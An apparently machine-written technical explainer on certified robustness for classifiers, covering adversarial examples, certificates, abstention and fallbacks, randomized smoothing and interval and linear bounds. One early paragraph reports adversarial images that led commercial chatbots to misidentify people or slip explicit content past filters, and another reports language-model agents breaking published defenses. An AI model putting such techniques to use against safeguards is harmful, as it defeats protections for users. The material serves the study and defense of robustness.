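# Certified robustness and abstention: the guarantees, the fallback costs and the trade-off with accuracy

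## Certificates, abstention and fallbacks in outline

Certified robustness is machine-learning research that tries to prove that a model's prediction would stay the same if somebody altered the input slightly. Most of this work deals with classifiers, models that give each input one label from a fixed list, such as the type of a traffic sign or "malware" or "harmless" for a piece of software. A procedure called a certifier attempts the proof for one input at a time. The attempt often fails. A system that requires proof then abstains, meaning that it withholds the model's prediction, and a fallback, such as a second model or a person, handles the input instead.

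### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known case appeared in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They shifted a photograph's colour values up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. The image classifier GoogLeNet had labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the review *Adversarial Examples* (2018), although the two pictures look identical to a human.

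Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples mostly with arithmetic. Much of what a neural network does is add up weighted inputs. Suppose *n* inputs carry weights of average size *m*, and an attacker moves each input by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the sum. The sum then rises by ε × *m* × *n*. No single pixel value changes by more than ε, but the effect on the sum grows with *n*, and a modest photograph contains over a hundred thousand colour values. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its ups and downs tend to cancel, which is why people rarely meet adversarial examples by accident even though attackers find them easily.

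Recent commercial systems still have this weakness. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used subtly altered images to mislead production models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. They made hundreds of attempts to get six models to misidentify a person or let explicit content past a filter, with success rates from 22% to 100%.

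Attacking a model and counting how many predictions survive can overstate its robustness, because an attack is a search that can miss adversarial examples. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the smallest harmful change an attack finds is only an upper bound on the smallest one that exists. If the best attack finds nothing closer than a distance of 3, the nearest adversarial example may still lie at 2.9 or at 0.1. A high survival rate may therefore reflect either a strong defense or a weak attack.

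This has happened many times. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Finding such breaks is also becoming automated. In the conference version of the same paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that language-model agents available in 2025 had together broken 37% of a collection of defenses taken from real research code.

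### Perturbation sets and distances

A proof has to start from a stated limit on how an attacker can alter the input. Without one, the attacker could replace a picture of a stop sign with a picture of a cat, and the label should then change. The perturbation set of an input is the set of all altered versions that the attacker is assumed able to produce. It usually contains everything within a fixed distance, called the radius, of the input.

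Two distances recur throughout the field. Write the changes to an image's colour values as δ₁, δ₂, and so on up to δₙ.

- The l-infinity distance is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. A radius of ε allows the attacker to alter every value at once, each by at most ε.
- The l2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). It works like a budget that the attacker can spend on a few large changes or many small ones.

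*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates the size of an l2 radius of 1.0 when colour values run from 0 to 1. Within that radius, an attacker could change one pixel by 255 steps on an 8-bit scale, ten pixels by 80 steps each, 100 by 25, or 1,000 by 8.

The l-infinity and l2 distances rule out different attacks, so a radius means little unless one knows which distance it refers to. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Raising every value by one step gives an l-infinity distance of 1/255, about the smallest possible, but an l2 distance of roughly 1.5, which is outside a radius of 1.0. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 gives a distance of exactly 1.0 under both measures, which is the maximum for l-infinity.

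### What a certifier proves

The prediction of a model *f* on an input *x* is stable if *f(x′)* = *f(x)* for every *x′* in the perturbation set *S(x)*. A certifier tries to establish this, either by bounding how much the model's scores could change or by counting the model's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. It returns a certificate if it succeeds, and "unknown" or "not certified" otherwise.

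A certifier is sound if it never certifies a prediction that some member of the perturbation set would change. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every stable prediction. Soundness makes a certificate worth having. Completeness is desirable but computationally demanding. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Most practical certifiers are incomplete and leave some stable predictions uncertified.

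"Not certified" can therefore mean either that an adversarial example exists nearby or that the certifier's reasoning was too loose to rule one out. Li and colleagues describe attacks as overestimating a model's robustness and certifiers as underestimating it.

A bug in the code can also make a certifier unsound, even if its method is sound on paper. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the certifier software that accompanied *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021). They rescaled the weights of an ordinary digit-recognition network in a way that triggered a bug. The software then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test predictions were both correct and certified at an l2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified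 inputs. To prevent such errors, they wrote a new certifier and used a program verifier to check its code against its specification.

Certificates are either deterministic or high-probability. A deterministic certificate proves that the prediction is stable, provided the code is correct. A high-probability certificate relies on random sampling and can be wrong. Cohen and colleagues set the permitted failure rate at 0.001, so for any one input there was at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which the prediction was not stable. That chance comes from the certifier's own random draws, which the attacker does not control. Over a million inputs, however, such a certifier could issue as many as a thousand false certificates on average.

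Neither kind of certificate shows that a prediction is correct. If a model confidently mistakes a 30 sign for an 80 sign, a certificate means that it would make the same mistake on every slightly altered version of the picture. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, observe that certifying correctness would require access to the true answer when the model is used, and no current method comes close. They also distinguish being robust from being certifiable, since a model may be very hard to fool even when there is no practical way to prove it.

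### One input through the system

*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes the arrangement as a model, a certifier and a fallback. One of its examples is a self-driving car that reads traffic signs.

The car's camera photographs a sign, and the model labels it "speed limit 50". The certifier then tries to prove that the model would give the same label to every picture within a preset radius of the photograph. If the proof succeeds, the car acts on the label. If it fails, the system abstains, discards the label even though it may well be right, and asks the driver to take over. An app store that scans submissions for malware might instead send uncertified cases to a human reviewer, and a login system might refuse access. A simpler model, a hand-written rule or a more precise but slower certifier could also serve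 as the fallback, though each would reduce accuracy, take time or cost money.

The certifier sees only the photograph that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered. The certificate still covers the original picture if the attacker moved it by no more than the radius. Because distance is symmetric, the original then lies within the radius of the altered picture, so both receive the same label. Lorenz and colleagues at one point describe a certificate as assurance that nobody manipulated the input, which is too strong. Somebody may have manipulated it, but no manipulation within the perturbation set changed the label.

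Some abstention is unavoidable, even with a perfect certifier. Suppose two inputs receive different labels and both labels are certified at radius *r*. Their perturbation sets cannot overlap, because an input in both sets would need two labels, so the two inputs must lie more than 2*r* apart. The system must therefore abstain in a strip between any two regions with different labels, unless the model is degenerate, such as one that gives every input the same label. Leino and colleagues build abstention into the model by adding an output that signals "cannot certify". They point out that in operation this is equivalent to attaching a routine that releases a prediction only when it can certify it.

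### Certifying a test set and certifying in use

Researchers mostly run certifiers in laboratory tests. They try to certify a model's predictions on a few hundred or a few thousand test inputs and report the share that succeeded. This share describes the model in general. Inputs that fail certification only lower the score, and once deployed, the model still returns a prediction for every input.

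Runtime certification runs the certifier on every input the deployed model receives. It yields a guarantee about that particular input, whereas a test-set score is an average that carries over only if later inputs resemble the test data. Lorenz and colleagues stress that an attacker has every reason to break that resemblance. The drawback of runtime certification is that each failed proof requires a decision about what to do. Abstention arises only at runtime, because that is when someone is waiting for an answer that the certifier has failed to support.

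Speed also matters more when a system is in use. The certifier that Cohen and colleagues ran in 2019 took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. That is acceptable for a researcher certifying 500 test images but too slow for a car approaching a junction. Leino and colleagues designed their method so that certifying takes almost no computation beyond running the model.

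### Measuring accuracy and abstention

The usual measures all come from sorting test inputs by whether the prediction was right and whether the certifier certified it. The following invented example uses 1,000 unaltered inputs.

| | Certified | Not certified | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | 600 | 250 | 850 |
| Wrong | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Total | 630 | 370 | 1,000 |

- Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the model labels correctly, is 850 out of 1,000, or 85%.
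- The certified ratio, the share of predictions certified whether right or wrong, is 630 out of 1,000, or 63%.
- Certified accuracy, the share both right and certified, is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%.
- The abstention rate, if the system runs the certifier in use and answers only when it succeeds, is 370 out of 1,000, or 37%. The remaining 63% is the coverage.
- Accuracy on answered inputs is 600 out of 630, or about 95%.

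All but the first depend on the radius. A larger radius makes the proof harder, so under an exact certifier the certified ratio and certified accuracy cannot rise, and the abstention rate cannot fall.

Names for these measures vary between papers. Leino and colleagues call certified accuracy "verified-robust accuracy", whereas Lorenz and colleagues call the certified ratio "certified robustness". Confusing certified accuracy with the certified ratio can be a serious mistake. In one experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, the networks averaged 8.8% accuracy on digit images carrying a trigger planted by an attacker. The certifier still certified 93.6% of their predictions at a radius of 0.05, and nearly all of those certified predictions were wrong.

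Accuracy on answered inputs can also make a system look better than it is, since a system that answered one easy question correctly and declined the other 999 would score 100%. Research on classifiers that may decline to answer therefore reports accuracy together with coverage, often by plotting one against the other, as in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025).

Certified accuracy counts the 250 predictions that were right but uncertified as failures, just like wrong answers. In use, the system abstains on them and calls the fallback, even though the model had the right label. These predictions are not necessarily all vulnerable to attack. If an attack changes 150 of them, at most 700 of the 1,000 predictions are both right and stable, and at least 600 are if the certifier is sound. The other 100 remain undecided until somebody finds a better attack or a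 tighter proof.

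## Randomized smoothing: a guarantee from many noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns a model that is hard to certify into one that is easy to certify. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the original model on all of them and returns the label with the most votes. If the winning label has a large enough majority, a proof guarantees that no small change to the input could overturn it. The proof doesn't depend on the model's internal design, so the method works on networks of any size. The drawback is that it takes a lot of computation, since the standard procedure runs the model about 100,000 times for each input.

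### The smoothed classifier

Call the ordinary model the base model, *f*. The noise is Gaussian, which means that each colour value in each copy receives its own random amount, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier, *g*, gives an input *x* the label that *f* is most likely to give to *x* plus noise:

*g(x)* = the label *c* with the largest probability P(*f*(*x* + ε) = *c*), where ε is the noise.

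This noise is far larger than the attacks it guards against. On an image with 150,528 colour values, noise with σ = 0.5 has an l2 length of about 194, whereas the certified radii at that noise level are below 2. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes "drown out" the small malicious one. An attacker can only move the centre of a large cloud of noisy copies, and after a small move the new cloud still overlaps heavily with the old one.

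The certificate covers the vote *g*, not the base model *f*. Suppose *f* were changed to mislabel only the exact photograph *x*. A noisy copy has zero probability of equalling *x* exactly, so the votes and the certificate would stay the same, even though *f(x)* would be wrong. A deployed system therefore has to release the winner of the vote. If it releases *f(x)* instead to save time, the guarantee does not cover that label.

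### The certified radius

Suppose that *f* gives noisy copies of *x* the label A with probability *pA*, and gives them the runner-up label B with probability *pB*. Cohen and colleagues proved that *g* returns A for every input whose l2 distance from *x* is less than

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*)).

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For example, 90% of the curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The radius grows with the noise level and with the winner's lead.

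In practice most people use a simpler, one-sided form. It assumes the worst about the remaining votes, namely that they all go to one rival, so that *pB* = 1 − *pA*. The formula then reduces to

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*pA*),

which is positive only if A has more than half the votes. With σ = 0.5 and *pA* = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. The simplification costs something when many labels share the remaining votes. If A has 60% and no other label has more than 10%, the full formula gives 0.38 and the one-sided form only 0.13. Cohen and colleagues found that the remaining votes usually go mostly to a single runner-up, in which case the two forms nearly agree.

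The proof works by imagining the least favourable base model that fits the observed votes. For the one-sided form it runs as follows.

1. Take any change to the input of l2 length *d*. It moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies by *d* and leaves the cloud's shape alone.
2. The only known fact about *f* is that it labels a share *pA* of the original cloud A. Many models fit that fact. The proof looks for the one that would lose the most A votes when the cloud moves.
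3. That model puts its A votes on points that are common in the old cloud and rare in the new one, which are the points on the side the cloud is leaving. It therefore divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the move and labels everything behind the boundary A. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about statistical tests, shows that no other model does worse.
4. For the region behind the boundary to hold a share *pA* of the old cloud, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(*pA*) ahead of *x*. After the move, the new centre is only σΦ⁻¹(*pA*) − *d* short of it, and A's share of the vote is Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − *d*/σ).
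5. This share stays above one half until the centre reaches the boundary, that is, as long as *d* < σΦ⁻¹(*pA*). The real model cannot do worse than the imagined one, so A still wins.

With σ = 0.5 and *pA* = 0.9, the worst-case boundary is 0.64 away. A change of length 0.3 leaves A with at least 75% of the votes. The proof of the full formula also bounds how fast the runner-up's share could grow, and *R* is the distance at which the two shares could become equal.

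Two earlier papers had proved smaller radii for the same construction. Cohen and colleagues showed that their radius *R* cannot be improved without further knowledge of the model because, for any change longer than *R*, some base model with the same vote shares would give a different label after smoothing. This worst case occurs with a two-label linear model, where the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. A neural network may be much more stable than its certificate shows. They also constructed a base model whose smoothed version returns the same label everywhere, although the formula certifies only an arbitrarily small radius at one input.

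The result also shows that the perturbations certified by vote shares under Gaussian noise form exactly an l2 ball. This guarantee gives little protection against an attacker who changes every pixel slightly.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute *pA* exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it from a finite number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues supplied two procedures. PREDICT finds the smoothed classifier's label, and CERTIFY finds the label and a radius. Both take a permitted error rate, α, usually 0.001.

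PREDICT runs the base model on *n* noisy copies and counts the votes for the two leading labels. It then computes the probability of a split at least this uneven if each of those votes were a fair coin toss. If the probability is at most α, PREDICT returns the leading label; otherwise it abstains. When 100 copies split between only two labels, PREDICT answers at 67 to 33 but abstains at 66 to 34. The probability that it returns a label other than *g(x)*, the smoothed classifier's prediction, is at most α, but *g(x)* may itself be wrong.

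CERTIFY works in two stages.

- It first runs a small batch, typically 100 noisy copies, and takes the leading label as its candidate.
- It then runs a fresh, much larger batch, typically 100,000 copies, and counts the votes for that candidate. From the count it computes a lower bound on *pA*. If the bound is above one half, CERTIFY returns the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains.

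CERTIFY draws a fresh batch because a label may lead the small first batch by chance, and counting the same votes again would bias the estimate upward. If the candidate chosen from the first batch is wrong, it will usually get less than half the votes in the second, and CERTIFY will abstain.

The lower bound is a Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard tool for estimating a proportion. After *k* votes out of *n*, it excludes every value of *pA* at which *k* or more votes would have had a probability of α or less. The bound exceeds the true *pA* in at most a fraction α of runs. The certificate's error rate comes from these runs, since the theorem itself is exact.

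PREDICT and CERTIFY can disagree about when to abstain. Suppose class A gets 40% of the votes, class B gets 10% and the rest are scattered among other classes. PREDICT compares only A with B, so it answers A with confidence after a modest number of votes. CERTIFY requires the top class to have more than half of all votes, so it abstains however many noisy copies it runs.

### A worked example

If σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and the base model labels 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies "speed limit 50", the raw share is 0.900 and the lower bound is about 0.890. Since Φ⁻¹(0.890) is about 1.23, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.23, or about 0.61. If *pA* were known to be exactly 0.9, the radius would be 0.64, so sampling uncertainty reduces it by about 0.03.

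If the label gets only 5,100 votes, the lower bound is about 0.494, which is below one half, so CERTIFY abstains. With the same share of a larger sample, 51,000 votes out of 100,000, the lower bound is about 0.505. CERTIFY then returns a certificate, but its radius is only 0.006. An attacker could exceed that radius by changing a single colour value by two steps on the 8-bit scale.

| Share of votes for the leading label | Radius from 10,000 copies | Radius from 100,000 copies | Radius if the share were known exactly |
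|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 51% | abstains | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| 60% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1.60 | 1.91 | unlimited |

### A close vote and a small radius

A system that uses smoothing at runtime can abstain for two reasons. The vote may be too close for CERTIFY to return a class, or CERTIFY may return a class with a valid certificate whose radius is smaller than the operator requires. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes withholding the prediction in the second case as the standard use of a certificate.

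Both reasons can be expressed as a threshold on the lower bound. Certifying a required radius *r* takes a lower bound above Φ(*r*/σ). With σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 needs a bound above 84.1%, and a radius of 1.0 needs one above 97.7%. The sign with 9,000 votes out of 10,000 meets the first requirement but not the second. At *r* = 0 the threshold is one half, which is the threshold CERTIFY itself uses to decide whether to abstain.

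The two cases need different remedies. More copies will settle a close vote unless it is a true tie; a steady 51% share can be shown to exceed one half after about 24,000 copies. They will not help the sign with a 90% share if the operator requires a radius of 1.0, because that share certifies a radius of only 0.64 even when it is known exactly. The operator would have to accept a smaller radius, train a base model that handles noise better, or raise σ. Raising σ increases the radius for a given share of votes, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise, which lowers the share and reduces accuracy.

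Settling a close vote also helps less than it seems to, because the resulting radius is too small for almost any practical requirement. A system that requires a useful radius would abstain anyway. Extra copies help most when the system needs only the smoothed classifier's label, as with PREDICT. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that PREDICT abstained on 12% of test images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Going from 100 to 10,000 copies raised the share of correct answers from 65% to 69% and the share of wrong answers from 23% to 30%, so most of the inputs that gained an answer got a wrong one. It also raised the time per prediction from 0.15 to 15 seconds.

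These rates are for ordinary images. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can make PREDICT abstain by altering an input until the vote is nearly tied, even when the true *g* would still return the same label.

### Why even a unanimous vote has a limited radius

Even if all *n* copies get the same label, *pA* may be slightly less than 1. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound on *pA* is then α^(1/*n*), so no certified radius can exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/*n*)). With α = 0.001, this limit grows very slowly as *n* increases.

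| Copies, all with the same label | Largest possible radius | With σ = 0.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Using ten times as many copies raises the limit on the certified radius by about half a σ at the lower end of the table's large samples, and by less as the samples grow. Because of this limit, certified accuracy in published results drops abruptly to zero. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 29% at a radius of 1.5 and zero at 2.0, just beyond the limit of 1.91. With σ = 1.0, where the limit is 3.81, they still certified 19% at 2.0.

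The cliff arises partly because the Clopper–Pearson bound is more cautious than necessary. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that when the true share is above α^(1/*n*), the bound can never exceed it, so the real error rate is zero rather than α. He proposes a version that adds one random draw to the calculation and has an error rate of exactly α. It gives larger radii without extra model runs, with most of the gain near the limit.

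Sample size also affects how often a system abstains. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) smoothed a model that flags high-risk patients from insurance records, with α = 0.01. At σ = 1.0, increasing the number of copies from 1,000 to 5,000 reduced the abstention rate from 8.12% to 3.63%. At σ = 0.1, the rate fell from 0.09% to 0.03%, and the median radius rose by 20%, almost exactly as much as the limit for a unanimous vote. The vote was therefore probably unanimous for most of those patients, with only the number of copies limiting the radius.

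### Noisy copies that a filter discards

One refinement is to ignore noisy copies on which the base model is unsure. The formula then needs care, because a label's share of the remaining copies can be much larger than its share of all copies. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, consider a filter that discards nine copies out of ten. If one label gets a 0.9 share of the remaining copies, only 0.09 of all copies both passed the filter and got that label.

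The theorem applies to the 0.09, because its proof tracks how much of a fixed region the cloud covers as it moves. The proof doesn't apply to a share of the survivors, because the number of survivors also changes as the cloud moves. Using that share can give too large a radius, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose σ = 1 and we keep only copies below −1, labeled 0, or above 1, labeled 1. At the input −0.1, label 0 has 57.6% of the surviving votes, so the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the label flips at 0, only 0.1 away. The two labels have 18.4% and 13.6% of all copies, and with these shares the full two-label formula gives exactly 0.1.

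The error has occurred in released software. Khilji and colleagues examined the image model of AuditVotes, a smoothing method that keeps a noisy copy only if the base model's confidence exceeds 0.9. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the flawed calculation gave 60.07% of test images as correctly labelled and certified. Including discarded copies in the denominator reduced the figure to 32.02%. Smoothing without any filter reached 39.17%, so the filter had made the certificates worse while appearing to improve them. Among 128 images chosen before running the model, Khilji and colleagues confirmed label changes inside the stated radius for 12. Correcting the error changes only the denominator and needs no additional model runs.

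### The cost in model runs

With the usual settings, one certificate takes 100,100 runs of the base model. On the NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used, this took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at this speed would take over 1,500 hours.

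Much of this sampling is unnecessary when the system only has to decide whether a prediction is stable at one required radius. If the first few dozen votes are evenly split, the other 99,900 are not needed to rule out a radius of 1.0. But the system cannot simply check after every vote and stop when the answer looks clear, because each check is another chance for a random run of votes to give the wrong answer. It also cannot draw a second sample after the first has failed, because the first test has already used up the permitted error rate.

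Voráček solves this with confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid however often one checks them. One version checks after 2, 4, 8, 16 copies and so on, and gives each check a share of α, with the shares totaling at most α. Another uses an imaginary gambler who bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if the true share were *p*. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. If the gambler does so, the system can reject *p* with α = 0.001.

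On CIFAR-10, the betting version needed an average of 531 copies to decide a radius of 0.5, 2,169 for 1.25 and 2,130 for 2.0. An earlier method that tried progressively larger fixed samples needed between 1,976 and 4,623. The betting version has the same error rate as the standard procedure, so using fewer copies does not weaken the guarantee. However, it shows only whether the prediction passes at the chosen radius, and it can still need a very large sample when an input's true vote share is very close to the threshold.

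Other methods reduce the computation further by weakening the guarantee. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the outcome of the vote in a single run, and Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of the voting with a test that takes little computation. Both calibrate the shortcut on sample inputs, so their error rates hold only on average over inputs like those samples, not for each input.

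### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) tries to calculate the effect of the noise without running the model on noisy copies. The method has four steps.

1. Run the base model once on the clean input, and compute how its internal features would respond to tiny changes in each input value.
2. Assume that the features respond to noise in proportion, as a straight line would. The model's raw class scores then follow an approximately Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread a formula provides. The formula also allows for some uncertainty in the weights of the model's last layer.
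3. Convert this into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. This conversion is the "Laplace bridge".
4. Draw 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often label A has the highest probability, and put the Clopper–Pearson bound for that count into *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*pA*). Abstain if the bound is at most one half.

Drawing a list of ten or a thousand numbers takes much less computation than running a neural network. On a data-centre graphics card, certification took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 for ordinary smoothing, and 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 123.5. The gain was greatest on small devices that cannot process many copies at once. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, certification with one small network took 1.4 seconds instead of 690.9, which is 494 times faster.

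Lin and colleagues present the results as formal guarantees, but the argument has gaps. The straight-line assumption is reasonable for very small noise, whereas noise with σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 length of about 28. Their error analysis covers only the conversion from Gaussian to Dirichlet, not the straight-line step, and it applies only when the spread of the class scores is small. The method does not reduce the radius to allow for error in either approximation. The Clopper–Pearson bound accounts for sampling error in the draws from the Dirichlet distribution, but not for the possibility that this distribution is the wrong one. More fundamentally, the smoothing theorem concerns one fixed model and a noise distribution that moves with the input. This method builds a new straight-line approximation at every input, so the theorem does not carry over from one input to its neighbours.

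Measurements by Lin and colleagues suggest that their approximation is far from the real vote. Ordinary smoothing usually requires a base model trained on noisy images. When they applied it with σ = 0.5 to CIFAR-10 models trained without noise, accuracy at radius 0 was 8.4%, slightly worse than guessing among ten classes. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, also with a model trained without noise, scored 85.4%. On ImageNet the figures were 0.4% and 67.0%. A faithful estimate of the majority vote would have reproduced ordinary smoothing's low accuracy. The high scores therefore belong to a different classifier, one that behaves much like the base model on clean images, and no theorem yet certifies its predictions. Until one does, the method's radii are fast estimates, and a system that abstains whenever it lacks a proof should not count them as certificates.

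## Interval bounds and other deterministic certifiers

Deterministic certifiers use the network's weights, without random noise or votes, to calculate limits on how far its scores could move while the input stays within the perturbation set. If the predicted class keeps the highest score even at those limits, the prediction is stable, and the certificate has no failure rate apart from rounding errors. The certificate also covers the ordinary model, so the system can release that model's own prediction. However, the calculation depends on how the network is built, and calculations that take little compute often give limits too wide to certify predictions that are in fact stable.

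These methods are easiest to follow on networks that alternate linear layers with ReLUs. A linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces each negative result with zero, so ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). The final layer gives one score per class. The margin over a rival class is the predicted class's score minus the rival's, and the prediction is stable if the margin over every rival stays positive throughout the perturbation set.

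### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds on every activation in the network, one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) describe the method for l-infinity perturbations of radius ε in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*.

1. Each input value can lie anywhere from ε below its actual value to ε above it. Write this range as a centre μ, the actual value, and a radius *r* = ε.
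2. A linear layer with weights *W* and constants *b* moves the centres to *W*μ + *b* and changes the radii to |*W*|*r*, where |*W*| is *W* without its minus signs. The signs drop out because an attacker can raise a sum by lowering an input with a negative weight just as well as by raising one with a positive weight.
3. A ReLU acts on the two ends of each range. A range from *l* to *u* becomes max(0, *l*) to max(0, *u*). This works because a ReLU never gives a smaller output for a larger input, and it works for other activation functions with the same property.
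4. After the last layer, the certifier computes the lowest possible margin over each rival. It certifies the prediction if all of these are positive.

Computing interval bounds requires two matrix multiplications per linear layer, one for the interval centres and one for the radii, so certifying an input takes about as much computation as running the model twice.

The final test is tighter if the certifier subtracts the class scores before bounding them. Suppose the predicted class's score is 2*h* and a rival's is *h*, where *h* lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Bounding the two scores separately gives a worst-case margin of 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4. Subtracting first gives a margin of *h*, which is at least 0.8. Gowal and colleagues do this by merging the subtraction into the weights of the last layer.

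### A stable prediction that intervals fail to certify

In this example, a network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, both equal to 0.5. Two hidden units, *h*₁ and *h*₂, both compute ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), and the margin is *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 0.1. The hidden units are always equal, so the margin is 0.1 for every input and no attack can change the label. With ε = 0.1, the interval calculation is as follows.

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Range |
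|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each input | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂, in each hidden unit | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| *h*₁ and *h*₂, after the ReLU | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Margin, *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 to 0.5 |

The computed lower bound on the margin is −0.3, so certification fails and the system abstains needlessly. That bound combines *h*₁ = 0.8 with *h*₂ = 1.2, which no input can produce, because *x*₁ + *x*₂ would have to equal both 0.8 and 1.2. Interval bounds give each unit's range separately and don't capture the fact that the two units move together.

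For any ε in this range, the radius of the margin is 4ε, so interval bounds succeed only when ε is below 0.025. More computing time doesn't help, because the calculation has already finished.

Larger networks contain many units that partly cancel in this way, and the error builds up from layer to layer. Developers can train a network to have tight interval bounds, but the bounds still fail to certify some stable predictions. Gowal and colleagues compared intervals with an exact solver on networks trained for interval bounds. On CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 2/255, about 5.9% of all test images were correctly labelled and could be proved stable by the solver but not by intervals. At 8/255, with a network trained for that radius, the figure was only 0.5%.

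### Linear bounds

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method that keeps track of shared inputs. It gives each unit a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the values feeding into it, rather than fixed numbers. For a ReLU whose input ranges from *l* to *u*, there are three cases.

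- If *l* is at least zero, the output equals the input, and one line describes it exactly.
- If *u* is at most zero, the output is always zero, which is also exact.
- If the range includes both negative and positive values, the ReLU bends inside it and no single line fits. The upper bound is then the line joining the two ends, *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), and the lower bound is a line α*z*, with α anywhere from 0 to 1. Such a unit is ambiguous (much of the literature says "unstable").

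The certifier then works backwards from the margin. It replaces each hidden unit by its lower line where the unit has a positive weight and by its upper line where the weight is negative, since it is looking for the worst case. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs are left, which gives a bound of the form

margin ≥ *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *c*.

Over an l-infinity ball of radius ε, the lowest value of the right-hand side is its value at the original input minus ε × (|*a*₁| + |*a*₂| + …). For an l2 ball, the Euclidean length of *a* replaces the sum of absolute values.

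In the example, with ε = 0.1, both hidden units receive sums between 0.8 and 1.2, so the lines are exact. The margin becomes (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ + *x*₂) + 0.1. The inputs cancel, leaving a lower bound of 0.1, which certifies the prediction. The same cancellation works up to ε = 0.5, twenty times the radius that intervals can certify.

Soon after that, it fails. At ε = 0.6 the sum ranges from −0.2 to 2.2, so both units are ambiguous. The certifier must use a lower line for *h*₁ and an upper line for *h*₂, and the two lines no longer cancel. Even with the best choice of α, the lower bound on the margin is about −0.08, although the true margin is still 0.1.

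Linear bounds take more computation than interval bounds, but the amount is predictable. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues could certify an input to a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. The calculation also suits graphics processors, which later versions use.
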